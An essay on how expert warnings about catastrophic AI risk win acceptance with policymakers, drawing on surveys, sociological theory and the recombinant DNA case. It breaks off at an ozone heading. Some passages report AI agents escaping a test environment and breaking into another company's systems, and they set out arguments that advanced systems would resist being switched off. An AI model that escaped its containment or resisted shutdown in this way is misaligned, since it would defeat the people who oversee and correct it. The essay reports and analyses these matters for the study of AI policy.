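# How Expert Assessments of Advanced AI Risk Gain Acceptance Among Policymakers

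## What it means for policymakers to accept a risk assessment

Policymakers, meaning the legislators, ministers, officials and advisers who take part in public decisions, rarely judge technical dangers for themselves. When they make decisions about a drug or a dam, they rely on expert assessments, which are specialists' judgements about how likely or how severe a harm is. This reliance goes unnoticed when the experts agree, but they disagree about advanced artificial intelligence. Some of the scientists who founded the field say that it could end in catastrophe, while others of equal standing say that the fear has no basis, and governments have to choose a course despite the disagreement.

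Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The cause could be misuse, such as someone using a model to design a pathogen, or the system's own actions. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Those who fear it mostly have in mind superintelligence, which nobody has built. A petition cited in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* defines superintelligence as AI that far outperforms every human at essentially all mental work.

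### Five degrees of acceptance

The sentence "the government has accepted the warning" can mean at least five things.

1. *Notice.* A policymaker knows that the assessment exists. On 16 September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, addressed a briefing for US senators, according to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.
2. *Belief.* The policymaker thinks the assessment true, or likely enough to matter. A senator who left that briefing persuaded and told nobody would have got this far.
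3. *Public endorsement.* The policymaker says so openly, as Senator Bernie Sanders did in November 2026 when, Common Dreams reported, he cited Hinton's concern and called for a pause in advanced AI development.
4. *Institutional adoption.* A public body builds the assessment into its routine work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tracks how well successive AI models can write laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens, as NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* describes.
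5. *Binding action.* A law or order compels somebody. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

A policymaker can stop at any of these stages. Donald Trump noticed the warnings that AI company insiders gave in September 2026 but called the fear of AI a "hoax", according to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further by proposing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist and create a Cabinet-level agency. In November they had only introduced the bill, so their endorsement had no legal force.

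The degrees of acceptance also don't have to come in order. In June, Trump's own administration issued a directive restricting who could use Anthropic's models, but a government that worried only about rival states might have issued the same order. Policymakers' actions therefore don't reveal which risk assessment they accepted, or whether they accepted any. Their beliefs are even harder to observe, because politicians can have reasons to profess more or less alarm than they feel.

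### What the experts claim

Hinton's central argument runs in three steps. People give an AI system a goal. The system works out intermediate goals that help it to reach the one it was given. Some of these may put it at odds with people, even to the point of wanting rid of them, though nobody asked for that and no malicious user took part. AI safety researchers have a name for the general idea, instrumental convergence: whatever its final goal, a capable system does better if it stays switched on, so systems with quite different goals would tend to resist being stopped. As for means, Hinton told the BBC that such a system could design biological viruses, mount cyberattacks or cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", in the account of NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

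Experts often reduce all this to one number, p(doom), their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Hinton's is 10–20%, which he calls a "gut feeling", according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. He told the BBC that a 10% chance of human extinction, potentially within a decade, was not unreasonable and that assuming 1% would be very foolish. He added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

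Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all". His example was a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In his view, the agents did what their makers had asked of them, inside enclosures that were "leaky and horribly designed", and better engineering would have prevented the break-in. Hinton saw the same incident as a stark warning about what agents can already do.

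Other dissenters object on different grounds, and an official who asked the following four what to do would not get a single answer. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that he regards superintelligence as a science-fiction term. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treat AI as a "normal technology" like electricity. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations change slowly and dangerous uses attract regulation, and they expect people to stay in control. If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm, chiefly by worsening ordinary problems such as inequality. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute fears a different catastrophe. In Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED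 feature, she warns of unreliable models in nuclear operations and complains that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence.

Individual experts may be unrepresentative, so several groups have polled large numbers of them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions to score them later, runs a standing panel of AI experts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked about two scenarios, one where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans in mental and physical tasks.

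In December 2024, a project called AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). MIT FutureTech, a research group, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 kinds of harm, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older and much smaller exercise, which brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk.

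| Who gave the estimate | Harm in question | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI researchers, as Portfolio reports | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Risk specialists, as GlobeNewswire reports | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
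| "Concerned" and "sceptical" participants, Forecasting Research Institute | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20% and 0.12% |

The figure of 10% appears repeatedly in this table, but most of the apparent agreement is false because the estimates concern different outcomes. One outcome is a $100 billion loss, which would be a bad year for insurers, while the researchers AI Impacts polled were considering the end of human power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains why such estimates are generally not comparable: experts leave out the time frame, mean different things by doom, and make different assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond. Wording also affects the answers within a single survey. AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when asked about the automation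 of every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2098.

Medians also don't show how widely experts' estimates vary. In the AI Impacts data, 51% of researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave them at least a 25% chance. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The results also depend on who answers. Only one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies because those researchers now publish less.

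### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looks for the reasons behind experts' differing estimates of AI risk. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, reported how well they knew eight technical concepts, read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again.

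The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals also tended to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". If he is right, experts give different probabilities because they disagree about what kind of thing AI is.

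The camps overlap. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. One minister may therefore hear that most experts are concerned and another that many think the risks are overstated, even though both briefings accurately describe the same experts.

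Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (His abstract says that 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Those who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and he infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, if people who are already worried read more about the risks. The passages he had respondents read, one of them by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, hardly changed anyone's views, though less than five minutes with an extract is a limited test. The sample included perhaps ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that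 funded the study.

### Why officials have to judge the judges

Officials can estimate how often bridges fall by counting past collapses, but they have no past AI catastrophes to count. Hinton doubts every estimate of the risk for this reason, because people have never before made anything that might soon be smarter than they are. Officials also can't wait to see whose forecasts come true. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which is to tie a forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. He observes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everyone. Forecasts of smaller harms can be tested this way. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of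 damage. But nobody knows whether forecasters who are good at predicting events of that size are also good at predicting extinction.

The argument is also technical. If most of the machine learning researchers in Field's sample could not explain instrumental convergence, a legislator can hardly check it in a forty-minute briefing.

Policymakers also face a problem of timing, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. By the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late, but governments have to set priorities and cannot prepare for every risk someone can imagine, such as an alien invasion. They conclude that officials should not act on the probabilities, partly because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. Hinton draws the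 opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that even a small chance of extinction deserves serious attention because extinction cannot be undone.

Officials then judge the people who make a claim rather than the claim itself, and the experts encourage this by telling them whom to discount. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) reports that Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's estimate by saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". Hinton answered that Huang wants to sell chips. LeCun says that many people in AI safety have an agenda.

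### Five candidate explanations

Evidence from history, recent politics and research on officials bears on five possible explanations for why one set of judges prevails over another.

Policymakers may accept a risk assessment because of the *evidence* for it. If evidence decides, acceptance should grow when measurements and arguments improve and shrink when they fail. They may also accept it because of the speaker's *standing*, meaning reputation, rank or prizes, whatever the argument. Hinton counts on his standing. The Greek site iefimerida reports that he told the makers of a documentary about AI that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he must stake all of it on this cause. But standing alone cannot determine whether policymakers side with Hinton or LeCun, because both hold the same Turing Award.

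An assessment can prevail through *institutional procedure*, when a body that officials recognise has produced or vetted it under known rules. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI is an attempt at this. An assessment can also prevail through *interests and power*, which include money, access and political advantage. Hinton thinks that Huang meets little political resistance in the United States because Huang "has Trump's ear" and because companies are afraid to alienate the president. Hinton is an opponent of Huang, but others can check the mechanism he describes. *Events* can also affect which assessment prevails. In a September 2026 article relayed by the Greek site Insider.gr, Bloomberg judged that the people who predict doom had seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

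These explanations overlap because the break-in was both an event and evidence about how well companies control their systems. To tell which of the two influenced a senator, a researcher has to find out whether he learned something from the break-in or was only frightened by it.

All five concern what causes acceptance. Whether an assessment deserves acceptance depends on whether it is sound. A minister may form a true belief because Hinton has a Nobel Prize, or a false one after reading every paper. Still, some causes of acceptance tend to favor true claims. A scientist's standing may rest on a record of being right, and a careful procedure catches errors, but a donor's wealth has no such connection with whether AI is dangerous. Acceptance is arbitrary when it depends on something with no bearing on whether the claim is true, such as whether a senator's flight arrives in time for the briefing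 that would have led him to take up Hinton's cause.

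## Theories of why some expert views prevail

Political scientists and sociologists began studying why governments listen to some experts and ignore others long before policymakers were briefed on advanced AI. They based their theories on whaling negotiations, Victorian lighthouses, irrigation wells and mental-health programmes, so the implications for AI must be inferred. Some of the theories must also be made more precise before any evidence could count against them.

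### Experts who agree with one another

Haas (1992), in the introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, argues that governments can't be counted on to know their own interests when a problem is new and technical, although scholars of international relations have often assumed that they do. A minister who first hears that refrigerants may be thinning the ozone layer can't tell whether a ban would help or hurt his country until somebody explains how the damage happens.

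The people who explain it often belong to what Haas calls an epistemic community. He means a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members have four things in common:

1. *Values.* They share principles that give them a reason to act.
2. *Causal beliefs.* They agree on what produces the problem and how a given policy would change it.
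3. *Tests of validity.* They agree on what counts as good evidence in their field.
4. *A policy enterprise.* They direct their professional skill at the same set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

Other groups have only some of the shared values, causal beliefs and methods that define an epistemic community. Economists as a whole are a profession, because they share methods but not values, while Keynesian economists may form an epistemic community. Members of an interest group want the same thing without agreeing on how the world works. Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond to findings that undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. In the whaling case in the same special issue, the scientists who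 studied whales were an epistemic community, but the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners were not.

Specialists gain influence when officials are uncertain. Officials often don't realise how little they understand, and it can take a crisis to make them depart from routine. In a crisis, they also no longer know who their allies are or which course will keep them in office. They turn to specialists, who explain causes, trace links to other issues and help to work out where the country's interest lies. The specialists also dismiss some options as unworkable, which narrows the choice before any politician makes it. Some then take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their view of the problem can outlast the crisis. The growth of the state has created more of these posts. Haas cites figures showing that 70 independent countries had about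 850 ministries around 1950, and that 140 countries had 2,500 by 1975.

He writes that when the evidence is ambiguous and such experts split into factions, officials have tended to settle the matter on political grounds. One of his contributors, John Ikenberry, found that the economists who planned the post-war settlement could agree only on matters removed from day-to-day politics.

Scholars have often identified epistemic communities only after they succeeded. Researchers who work backwards from a treaty will usually find experts who wanted it, but they will miss equally united groups whose advice was ignored and produced no treaty. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes most later work for focusing narrowly on groups of scientists and examining single cases. Haas had wanted researchers to go further by identifying the members and their beliefs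 from early publications and testimony, and by comparing countries where the members were active with countries where they were not, before, during and after that activity.

It is also unclear how united the experts have to be. Adler (1992) studied the American strategists whose ideas were the starting point for the agreement with the Soviet Union on anti-ballistic missiles, and suggested that they were several factions partly united against shared rivals.

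AI researchers as a whole do not meet the definition of an epistemic community, because the two clusters in Field's survey disagree about causes and their dispute over p(doom) is partly about what counts as evidence. The researchers who fear loss of control might qualify on their own. If so, they would probably gain influence after a shock, especially where some of them already hold government posts. Governments are also likely to adopt measures that don't depend on settling this dispute, such as testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, sooner than measures that make sense only if AI may escape control.

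### Who counts as a scientist

When Jensen Huang dismissed Hinton's estimate, he was trying to put it outside science. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examines scientists who did this to their rivals. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn asked what people gain by drawing the line around science in a particular place, whereas philosophers had long looked for the property that separates science from everything else. He called it boundary work when people credit science with selected qualities so that some other activity falls outside it. Scientists can use boundary work to win authority and jobs, to deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and to keep politicians out of their research.

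Gieryn's main example is the physicist John Tyndall, who worked at the Royal Institution in London when British scientists had few posts and little money. The clergy controlled much of education, and many Britons thought engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs with little help from science. Tyndall described science as useful and empirical when he argued against the clergy. He encouraged a plan, never carried out, to have the nation pray for one hospital and compare its death rates before and after. When he argued against the engineers, he described science as theoretical and said it needed no more practical justification than Homer's *Iliad* did. Tyndall chose whichever description favoured scientists over the rival he was facing, but Gieryn doesn't accuse him of dishonesty, because science really is both practical and theoretical.

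The phrenologists of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, who claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, lost such a dispute. Their leading advocate, George Combe, held that the cerebellum governed sexual activity and was larger in men. William Hamilton, a philosopher, took measurements and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, and Hamilton retorted that a science of proportions with no agreed scale was not worth arguing about. Combe told his audiences to look for themselves and compared himself to Galileo. But institutions backed his opponents. Edinburgh University denied him a chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to let him form a phrenological section.

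Hamilton's complaint about the missing scale resembles what sceptics now say about p(doom), but the resemblance doesn't show that AI risk is like phrenology. The balance of power is different, because neither camp can expel the other when Hinton and LeCun both hold the Turing Award. If boundary work decides which view prevails, critics are likely to spend more effort denying that the warnings are science than rebutting them step by step, and officials are likely to take the warnings more seriously once academies, journals or government laboratories take up the work, even if the evidence stays the same.

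Gieryn's own cases show that the label of science can matter little. Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses from 1866 and pressed for more fundamental research. The government sided with the engineers who opposed him because they already held high civil office, and he resigned in protest in 1882. Scientists had shut Combe out, but he still successfully lobbied for rehabilitation programmes in prisons. He argued that prisoners should train for work that suited their innate capacities, which an examiner would discover by feeling their heads.

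### What counts as proof in different countries

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, examined the scientists who advise two American regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. They work with what she calls regulatory science, which exists because an agency has to make a decision, such as whether a pesticide may stay on sale. In ordinary research, scientists pick their questions, publish when they are ready and answer mainly to colleagues. Companies and agencies produce much of regulatory science to a deadline, when little is known and the standards of good work are in dispute. Courts and legislators then examine it, and an opponent with money can nearly always find a flaw.

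Regulators can't end a dispute by declaring that science has settled it. Jasanoff found that advisers and agencies did better when they negotiated which questions were scientific and which were political. *Boundary work*, a short account of this literature, calls this practice a strategic demarcation of tasks. Once both sides agree on the division, they can defend it as if it had always existed.

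Sheila Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares how the United States, Britain and Germany handled biotechnology, and concludes that each public has its own settled expectations of how the state should test a claim before acting on it. Americans expect interested parties to contest claims openly, and favour formal, numerical proof that can withstand the challenge. The British put more trust in experienced people with a record of public service. Germans look for a body that represents all the relevant groups. The same report may therefore convince one government but not another. Peter Haas's theory depends on expert agreement influencing governments in different countries, but he concedes that states often react differently to identical evidence, and cites studies of how Britain and the United States treated the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin.

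The theory that countries have different cultures of proof implies that American officials will argue over measurements of AI risk and that British officials will ask who vouches for a claim about it. But these cultures change slowly, so if a government moved from alarm to dismissal in two years, its culture could hardly explain the move. And with only three countries to compare, an analyst can attribute almost any difference to culture. The theory explains the reasons officials give better than it explains when they change their minds.

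### Credible, relevant and fair

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) starts with one scientist and one decision-maker. If the two never talk, the scientist is likely to answer a question the decision-maker doesn't have. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision-maker must choose whom to believe. If there is also a second decision-maker, the two decision-makers may quarrel over whether the experts were fairly chosen and whose concerns they studied.

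Information needs salience, credibility and legitimacy. It is *salient* if it bears on a choice somebody faces and arrives in time. It is *credible* if the user thinks it is technically sound, and *legitimate* if the user thinks the process that produced it was unbiased and considered the right people's interests. Different audiences judge all three differently. Officials often assess credibility "by proxy", based on who took part, the procedure, and whether the organisation has been right before.

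Cash and colleagues think that information has to reach a minimum level of credibility, salience and legitimacy, and that excellence in one doesn't make up for failure in another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that were of little interest to its main audience, the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, and those governments largely ignored it.

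Improving one quality can damage another:

- If officials help to set the questions, the answers become more relevant but may look political, which costs credibility.
- If scientists shut officials out to protect their independence, they may gain credibility and lose touch with what the officials need to know.
- If the organisers admit more groups, more people think the process fair, but the new participants may change the question until it no longer helps the official who first asked it. Critics may also say that politics has tainted the science.

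Sometimes all three rise together, as they did in southwestern Nebraska, where farmers draw on a shrinking aquifer. Farmers and water managers told modellers what they wanted to know, such as the effects of capping pumping or switching from corn to wheat. Federal scientists built the models under peer review, and local technicians supplied readings from the wells. The manager of the water district and a county farm adviser carried questions and results between them. Both answered to local people as well as to state bodies or the university. Scholars use the term "boundary organisation" for an organisation that works between scientists and government and is accountable to both. Several Texas districts had nobody in that role. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to regulate pumping but had no information that would persuade their constituents.

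The Texas comparison is better evidence than a single success story, but the Texas managers wanted the information, and a framework based on people seeking help explains little about a government that would rather not know. Farmers also learn within a few seasons whether rain forecasts are reliable. Cash and colleagues count such a track record as a source of credibility, but nobody can build one by forecasting human extinction.

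Their thresholds are also hard to test. They insist that thresholds exist but don't say where, and they accept that the levels shift between issues and over time, so after any failure a researcher can name a quality that must have fallen short. The group's later *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) makes the modest claim that efforts are "more likely to be effective" when they raise credibility, salience and legitimacy together. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* offers a firmer test by predicting in advance that policy trials open to outside participants will score high on legitimacy but only moderately on credibility and salience.

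A similar forecast is possible for AI. Officials would probably make more use of measurements they helped to specify, such as whether a model can write a protocol for a dangerous pathogen, than of any probability of extinction. They would probably see tests that a company runs on its own models as relevant but not very credible. A large international panel would probably be fairer than other sources, but slower and less relevant.

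### Being ready at the right moment

Policymakers may ignore an assessment that is sound, relevant and fair because it arrives at the wrong time. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon studied why policymakers take up an idea when they do. He based the book largely on interviews about health and transport policy with officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington.

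Kingdon describes three largely separate processes. In one, officials come to see a condition as a *problem*, because a statistic worsens or a crash occurs. In another, specialists draft *proposals* and revise them for years, often with no particular crisis in view, and the ones that last are those that look workable and that politicians will tolerate. The third is *politics*, where conditions change with elections, campaigns and shifts in public mood. Occasionally a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and a policy window opens briefly. People whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs wait for this window, then attach the proposal they already have to the problem everyone is talking about. If they are too slow, attention moves elsewhere or officials decide that they have done enough.

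Shocks also play a large part in Haas's account, but there officials respond by looking for somebody who understands the problem, and they may come to see their own interests differently. Kingdon's entrepreneurs need to have a draft ready beforehand, but they don't need to change anyone's understanding. Researchers can use the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 to compare the two accounts. If Kingdon is right, the measures politicians then took up should closely match texts written before July. If officials learned something, the measures should deal with what the break-in revealed, and officials should be able to explain what they learned.

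The policy-window account gives luck a larger role than any other theory here. Success depends on which proposals happened to be ready when the window opened, and a better one may have been six months from completion. But analysts tend to infer that a window was open from the fact that a law passed, which makes the theory impossible to disprove. To test it on AI, a researcher would have to specify in advance which events should open a window and for how long.

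### Slow and indirect uses of research

All of these accounts focus on moments when an official takes advice. Carol Weiss, who worked extensively with the US government, doubted that most influence happens in such moments. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) distinguishes seven things people mean when they say that policymakers used research. An official may apply a finding to an existing problem, which is what most researchers hope for. An official may also cite a study to support a position taken long before, as when a senator cites Hinton in support of a bill he had already planned, without having learned anything from him. Or an official may commission a study to delay a decision.

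In a 1977 article, Weiss wrote that officials use research mainly "to orient themselves to problems". She drew on interviews with people who made decisions about mental-health policy. Concepts from research reached them through colleagues, conferences and newspapers, and after some years seemed to be common sense. By then an official might be unable to name a single study. Weiss called this process enlightenment, but she recognized a flaw in it, because nobody checks the ideas that spread this way. Mistaken findings can spread as easily as sound ones, and people who can't remember where an idea came from can't check whether it held up.

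If expert views prevail through slow diffusion, counting the laws that followed a particular report will miss most of its effect. Phrases such as "loss of control" should spread through official documents well before any binding rules appear, and should remain in use after the minister who first used them has left. Researchers may give ideas too much credit, since almost any policy resembles something published earlier. Checking the order of events offers some protection against this error. If the vocabulary appears only after a crisis or a lobbying campaign, slow diffusion is a poor explanation for it.

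### Experts chosen because they suit

The most sceptical explanation is that policymakers decide first and then turn to experts who support the decision. Sociologists in the tradition of Marx and Karl Mannheim treat professed ideas as tools that people use to compete for advantage. Haas accepts that leaders may consult experts to justify what they already want to do, and to have somebody to blame if it goes wrong. His contributors disagree about this. Those who draw on organisation theory expect a leader in a crisis to defer to whoever has credible technical advice, while those who draw on the study of politics expect a leader to defer only to advice that serves existing aims and brings in allies.

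An interest group can promote the expert views it favors without corrupting anyone. When experts disagree sincerely, it only needs to find the ones whose conclusions it likes and pay for their research, travel and publicity. *Merchants of Doubt* (Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, 2010) describes how American tobacco companies financed scientists and spokesmen who kept the dangers of smoking in question. Haas reviews studies of less visible selection by what Americans call iron triangles, small circles of lobbyists, legislators and agency officials who settle technical policy among themselves and decide which new ideas get a hearing.

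He also gives examples of experts who refused to say what was wanted of them. Atmospheric scientists employed by industry stood by their findings on ozone against their company's immediate interests. C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to condemn it on medical grounds. These cases show that money and office don't always determine what an expert will say, but they show little about whom politicians will listen to, because a politician who dislikes one expert's answer can ask another.

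A more serious objection is that interests are hard to identify when nobody understands the problem. Huang gains if customers keep buying chips. But a leading AI company might gain from strict rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, or lose because the rules slow it down. An analyst who chooses between these motives afterwards can explain any outcome. The account is testable only if somebody records, before the decision, what each donor, company and faction wants.

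Adler's study of arms control suggests how interests and expertise might work together. He describes an evolutionary process in which politicians select among new ideas, and the ideas they select persist and spread to other countries. Evidence and argument could then determine which ideas politicians consider, while power determines which ones they adopt. In that case, AI policy would depend on experts for its options but not for the choice among them, and a researcher would need to study both stages to explain the outcome.

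### Putting the theories at risk

Several of these theories could help explain the same decision. A break-in might open a policy window, the draft adopted while it was open might come from an epistemic community, and a company might have paid for the conference where officials first heard of the draft. Observations help distinguish the theories when one theory can explain them and another can't. The table's one-year limit for Kingdon is a matter of choice, but without some limit no delay could count as evidence against his theory.

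| Theory | Prediction for AI | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Haas: epistemic communities | After a shock, researchers who fear loss of control gain influence, most of all where some already hold government posts. Measures that assume AI may escape control come last. | A government imposes binding rules against loss of control while experts are still split and none of the worried camp advises it. |
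| Gieryn: boundary work | Critics mainly deny that the warnings are science. Officials respond more once academies, journals or government laboratories take up the work, even without new evidence. | Officials act on warnings that scientific bodies have refused to endorse, or stay unmoved after those bodies endorse them. |
| Jasanoff: national ways of testing claims | American officials dispute measurements, while British officials rely on trusted people. The same report fares differently in the two countries. | Officials in both countries give the same kinds of reasons for their response, or one country reverses course within a few years. |
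| Cash and colleagues: salience, credibility, legitimacy | Officials use tests they helped to specify more than estimates of extinction. Broad panels seem fairer but less relevant than specialised laboratories. | Officials act on an assessment that they themselves rate as irrelevant, unsound or unfair. |
| Kingdon: policy windows | Binding rules come within a year of a shock or a change of government, and follow drafts that already existed. | Binding rules come in a quiet period, or officials write them from scratch after the shock. |
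| Weiss: slow, indirect use | The vocabulary of AI risk spreads through official documents years before binding rules, and survives changes of government. | The vocabulary appears only after an event or campaign, and disappears with the politicians who used it. |
| Selection by interests | Officials cite experts whose advice suits their donors, voters or industrial plans, and change experts when those interests change. | Officials impose costs on their own backers, over objections already on record, and cite experts whom those backers dispute. |

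## Historical cases: recombinant DNA, ozone, nuclear winter and colliders

Governments faced expert claims about very large, unfamiliar harms long before anyone briefed them on AI. Four well-documented cases concern gene splicing in the 1970s, the chemicals that attack the ozone layer, the climate after a nuclear war, and a particle collider that opened on Long Island in 2000. The people who raised the alarm differed in rank and in what they stood to lose, and some had far more evidence than others. Governments' responses ranged from a worldwide phase-out to doing nothing, so the cases offer a rough test of the theories.

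### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object. Berg could not rule out that escaped bacteria would harm people, so he put off inserting the genes. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, nobody could say at the time whether organisms with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different species) could endanger public health, whether it was ethical to move genes between species, or whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of people.

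The discussion stayed within a small circle until 1973, when scientists at a conference on nucleic acids decided to make their worries public. In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including the Nobel laureate James Watson, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. *Trust in Science* describes the two kinds of experiment they asked researchers everywhere to stop. The first added new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins to self-copying loops of DNA. The second joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to self-copying DNA.

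The 1974 letter "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked scientists to halt some experiments, but conceded that there was little data and that its concern rested on a judgement of possible danger. The standing of the scientists who signed it made up for much of this. They were best placed to do the experiments and had the most to lose from a halt, so it was hard to accuse them of exaggerating for gain. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

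About 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists, then met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They replaced part of the ban with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and some work required weakened bacteria that would die outside it. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned these precautions into guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow but private companies did not. Congress debated several bills to cover everyone doing such research but passed none.

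Not all biologists had welcomed such caution. At an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale complained that precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow the search for a cancer cure. He said "it behooves us to accept some risk", according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

Critics of the 1975 meeting have mostly attacked its choice of subject. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by saying that participants would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or biological warfare. The organisers knew about these issues. Berg had corresponded about them with the bioethicist Leon Kass, and shortly before the meeting he received a letter asking for answers from Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin. Quade reminded him that Watson, Kass and others had been urging the public to discuss the moral and political side of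 genetic engineering. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, which compares the American and German debates, finds that from 1975 to 1977 Americans argued less about how far people should alter human nature and more about accidental release, regulation and the freedom of research.

The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that this narrowing served the scientists, because only they were qualified to judge laboratory safety. Defenders answer that a four-day meeting could settle only technical questions. Both accounts fit the record. In any case, states were dealing with biological warfare separately. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar, and that governments organised the treaty, while individual scientists organised the meeting.

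The danger now looks smaller than the letter's signatories feared. NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found that it infected mice far less readily than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and nobody has traced an epidemic to a recombinant organism. Watson came to regret signing the letter. But the lack of a traced epidemic doesn't show whether his regret was justified, because either harmless experiments or effective precautions could explain it.

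### The ozone layer

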